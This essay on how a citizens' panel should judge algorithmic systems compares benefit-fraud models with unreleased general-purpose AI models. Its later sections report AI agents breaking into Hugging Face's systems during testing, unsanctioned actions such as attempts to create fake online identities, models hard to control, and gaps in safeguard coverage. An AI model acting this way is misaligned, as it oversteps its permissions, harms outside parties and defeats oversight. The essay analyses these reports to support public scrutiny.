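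The panel cannot decide from counts alone whether finding one fraud justifies investigating three honest people. The answer depends partly on what an investigation involves. For one British benefit tool, DWP reports a median delay of one day for people whose payments officials then approve. In Amsterdam, investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. A panel might accept 4,900 investigations if each meant a one-day delay, but reject the same number if each meant a home visit.

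The panel also has to choose what "fair" means. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of fairness for Amsterdam's original model. Among people whose applications gave no reason for investigation, the model flagged about 44% of those without Dutch nationality and 26% of those with it. By this measure, it treated non-Dutch applicants worse. But among the people it flagged, about 33% of non-Dutch applicants and 40% of Dutch applicants had done nothing to warrant it, so a flag was more likely to be a mistake for a Dutch applicant.

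Better engineering can't remove this conflict. When groups really differ in how many of their applications deserve investigation, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a value judgement, and a panel is well placed to make such judgements once somebody has explained the choices.

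Some of the figures are also less certain than they look. Staff can find missed frauds only by checking claims that the tool did not flag. Suppose they check 1,000 of the 93,500 unflagged claims at random and find four frauds. The best estimate would be about 370 missed frauds, but because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 950. The tool might then catch anywhere from 63 to 94 of every 100 frauds, and the document should give that range instead of only "80%".

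### What a real record provides

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* is a published record for a real fraud tool. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, a British benefit, can ask for an advance, and the model scores the risk that a request is fraudulent. The record follows the UK's two-tier template, so it covers many of the eleven items.

It gives useful detail about the human role. An official makes every decision to refuse a flagged request. The official doesn't see a risk score or know that the model chose the case, and some cases come from a random control group. These are sensible precautions against officials simply agreeing with the model.

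The record is much weaker on performance. DWP states the model is "around 3 times more effective" at identifying fraud risk than random selection. If 2 of every 100 requests were fraudulent, roughly 6 of every 100 requests the model flagged would be fraudulent and 94 would be honest. If 20 of every 100 were fraudulent, 60 of every 100 flagged would be fraudulent and 40 would be honest. The record doesn't give the actual fraud rate, so a reader can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

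DWP may not know precisely what proportion of requests are fraudulent either. It has no formal programme of random checks to measure this, according to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to Parliament from DWP's permanent secretary. The record refers to "measurable savings", while Schofield puts the direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials refused. Schofield adds that DWP's wider controls have indirectly prevented much more fraud.

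Seventeen fields in the record contain only a note that DWP has withheld the answer under freedom of information law. They include the model's name and how often DWP uses it. In an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, the government said that fraudsters could exploit details of how such algorithms work. That may justify hiding which details of a claim raise its score, but a fraudster could do little with the number of honest people the model flags.

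DWP also judged the tool's fairness itself. Its fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) finds "minimal concerns" of discrimination, but reports that the model was more likely to refer people in some age groups and less likely to be right about them. DWP could measure only one of nine legally protected characteristics, age, because too few claimants had answered questions about the others. The assessment counts a referral as correct if an official refuses payment, so an official who wrongly refuses an honest claimant makes the model look more accurate.

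The IMA, a citizens' rights watchdog outside DWP, looked into possible discrimination by nationality. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the watchdog sought assurances from DWP and closed the matter with no further action. A panel would want to ask the IMA which figures it had seen.

### A model with no single use

A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the 6,500 flagged claims, because people use it for thousands of different tasks. If a hospital wants to build a medicines chatbot on one, the panel can judge that use with the same eleven items. But the list has to change if the panel is deciding whether anyone should release the model at all.

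AI companies now largely decide for themselves whether to deploy a model, and some of their staff are worried about this. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes internal debates at the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and the sources said these unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models.

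The sources are anonymous, so a panel could not question them or see the tests. They were probably better placed than outsiders to know about the models, but worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The report is good evidence of a serious disagreement, but weaker evidence about who is right.

The table shows how five parts of the document would change.

| For the benefits tool | For an unreleased general-purpose model |
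|---|---|
| Options: use, trial or rejection | Options: public release, access for vetted organisations, limited products, internal use only, or no further training |
| Errors on claims | What harmful tasks testers got the model to do |
| Officials who review flagged claims | Safeguards, how often they fail, and where they do not run |
| Complaints and wrongful refusals | Incidents during testing and use |
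| Harm to claimants | Harm to anyone, including harm from the company's own use |

Companies have already tried several of the options. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI planned to give a similar model only to a small set of companies. In August OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Mills's report includes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products for science, mathematics or business that draw on them.

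Anthropic said in its reply to Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," though internal use may sound like the cautious choice. Its staff already use an unreleased system, Model 2, heavily for coding, generating data and tasks it carries out as an agent. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has no plans to release it. A panel would need to know what such a model can reach on the company's computers, who can switch it off, and who outside the company would learn of a failure. It should also ask who gains, because internal use gives the company the benefits while exposing outsiders to some of the risks.

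Misuse figures should be read differently from error rates because an attacker can keep trying. If testers bypass a safeguard in 3 of 100 attempts, a benefits official might consider that a low rate. At the same rate, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The document should therefore state how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were, and what a single success would allow someone to do.

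The panel needs to know how much of the model's use its safeguards cover, as well as how well they work. For example, Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, over eleven months, these filters did not cover 133 million chats with contractors. A test of how well the filters work would not have shown this gap.

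Incidents are easier for lay people to understand than test scores, but they also need context. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. A panel should ask how many test runs there were, because 19 in 100 would be much more worrying than 19 in 100,000.

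A company may have to withhold more about such a model than about a benefits tool. It helps to ask the people who see the full text whether the cuts are justified, as Anthropic has committed to doing with internal and external reviewers of a risk report. A panel's document could print the reviewers' answers beside the company's reasons for the cuts.

### Objections

Critics could object that even a carefully written short document will mislead people. "94.7% accurate" makes the benefits tool sound excellent, while "three in four flagged claims are honest" makes it sound hopeless, although it finds 12 times as many frauds as random checks would. Printing the counts together reduces the problem, as does testing the page on a few people outside the panel by asking them how many flagged claims are honest. But somebody still has to decide which number goes at the top, and no choice is neutral.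 An oversight board that includes supporters and opponents of the tool could at least agree on the choice openly.

Developers may also write to persuade, and they can do so without lying by reporting "3 times more effective" instead of the number of honest people flagged. Campaigners can do the same. The headline of the Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) is accurate, but it leaves out that a third of the flagged claims did turn out to be wrong. The panel's organisers should therefore write the document themselves, from fixed questions that the supplier has to answer, and print "not measured" where it has no answer. They should then invite both the supplier and its critics to correct the facts. This takes time and money, and the organisers need some independence from the buyer, because a benefits office that wants the tool also has reasons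 to persuade the panel.

The objection about general-purpose models is harder to answer, because nobody can list everything that people will do with one. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers dangerous misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* points out that this list doesn't include every catastrophic risk, and everyday harms are even more varied. The document can state what the tests covered, what they left out and which events would reopen the decision. That is enough only if the company can still reverse its choice when something unexpected happens. The company can withdraw access from vetted organisations after six months, but it can't recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. The case for starting with a reversible option is therefore stronger when the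 list of harms is less complete.
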